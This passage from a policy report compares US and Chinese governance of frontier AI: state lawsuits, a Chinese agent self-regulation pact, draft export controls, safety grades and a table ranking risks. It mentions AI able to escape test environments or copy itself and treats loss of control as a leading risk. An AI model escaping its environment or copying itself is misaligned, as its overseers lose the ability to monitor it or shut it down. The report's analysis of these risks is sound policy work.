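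The United States regulates frontier AI mainly through its states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The state sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without proper oversight. About a dozen states are suing the company, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Lawsuits can make a company more careful, but they usually start after the damage is done.

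China's national government has more direct control over its companies. Since 2023, it has required many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register, with a strong emphasis on political content. Measures for autonomous agents are newer. On 4 November 2026, a state-backed research academy and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, 2026). Its 20 signatories promise to assess risks, monitor agents as they run and shut them down if they behave abnormally.

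Beijing has also proposed controls on AI exports. The draft of 16 October would ban the export of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping from test environments or copying itself, unless it is already public. Companies would need a licence to export a frontier model, defined as one that has at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ operations in training or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the "automatic" licences in the draft would amount to more than paperwork. Strict enforcement could reduce misuse of Chinese models abroad, but it would do little about loss of control inside China because the rules cover only exports.

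Safety practices also vary among companies within each country. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI safety, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. It gave Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek D grades, and Alibaba did slightly worse. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they probably understate precautions that Chinese companies keep private. Still, they suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is.

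### Whom people trust

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted three powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

The answers reflect reputation, since few respondents can have known much about any power's AI rules. They also predate the incidents of 2026, which mostly involved American companies. They matter for diplomacy because an American government that asks others to accept its lead as safe cannot count on most people abroad to agree.

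### The risks compared

In the table, a strong judgement rests on documented events or clear differences in capability, and a weak one rests mainly on argument or very incomplete evidence.

| Risk | Hostile intent needed? | States the evidence points to | Strength of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | United States first, then China | Strong on who faces it first, weak on who is more careful |
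| Misuse by others | Only by the user | China, through open weights | Moderate, and it could change with one American release |
| State hacking with AI | Yes | China, then Russia, North Korea and Iran | Strong that all four do it, weak on how they compare with Western states |
| Military escalation | No, fear can be enough | United States, Russia and China for the scale of a war; Russia and North Korea for risky automation | Strong on scale, weak on automation |
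| Domestic repression | Yes, towards a state's own people | China | Strong |
| Global dominance through AI | Not at first | United States | Weak, because it depends on forecasts |
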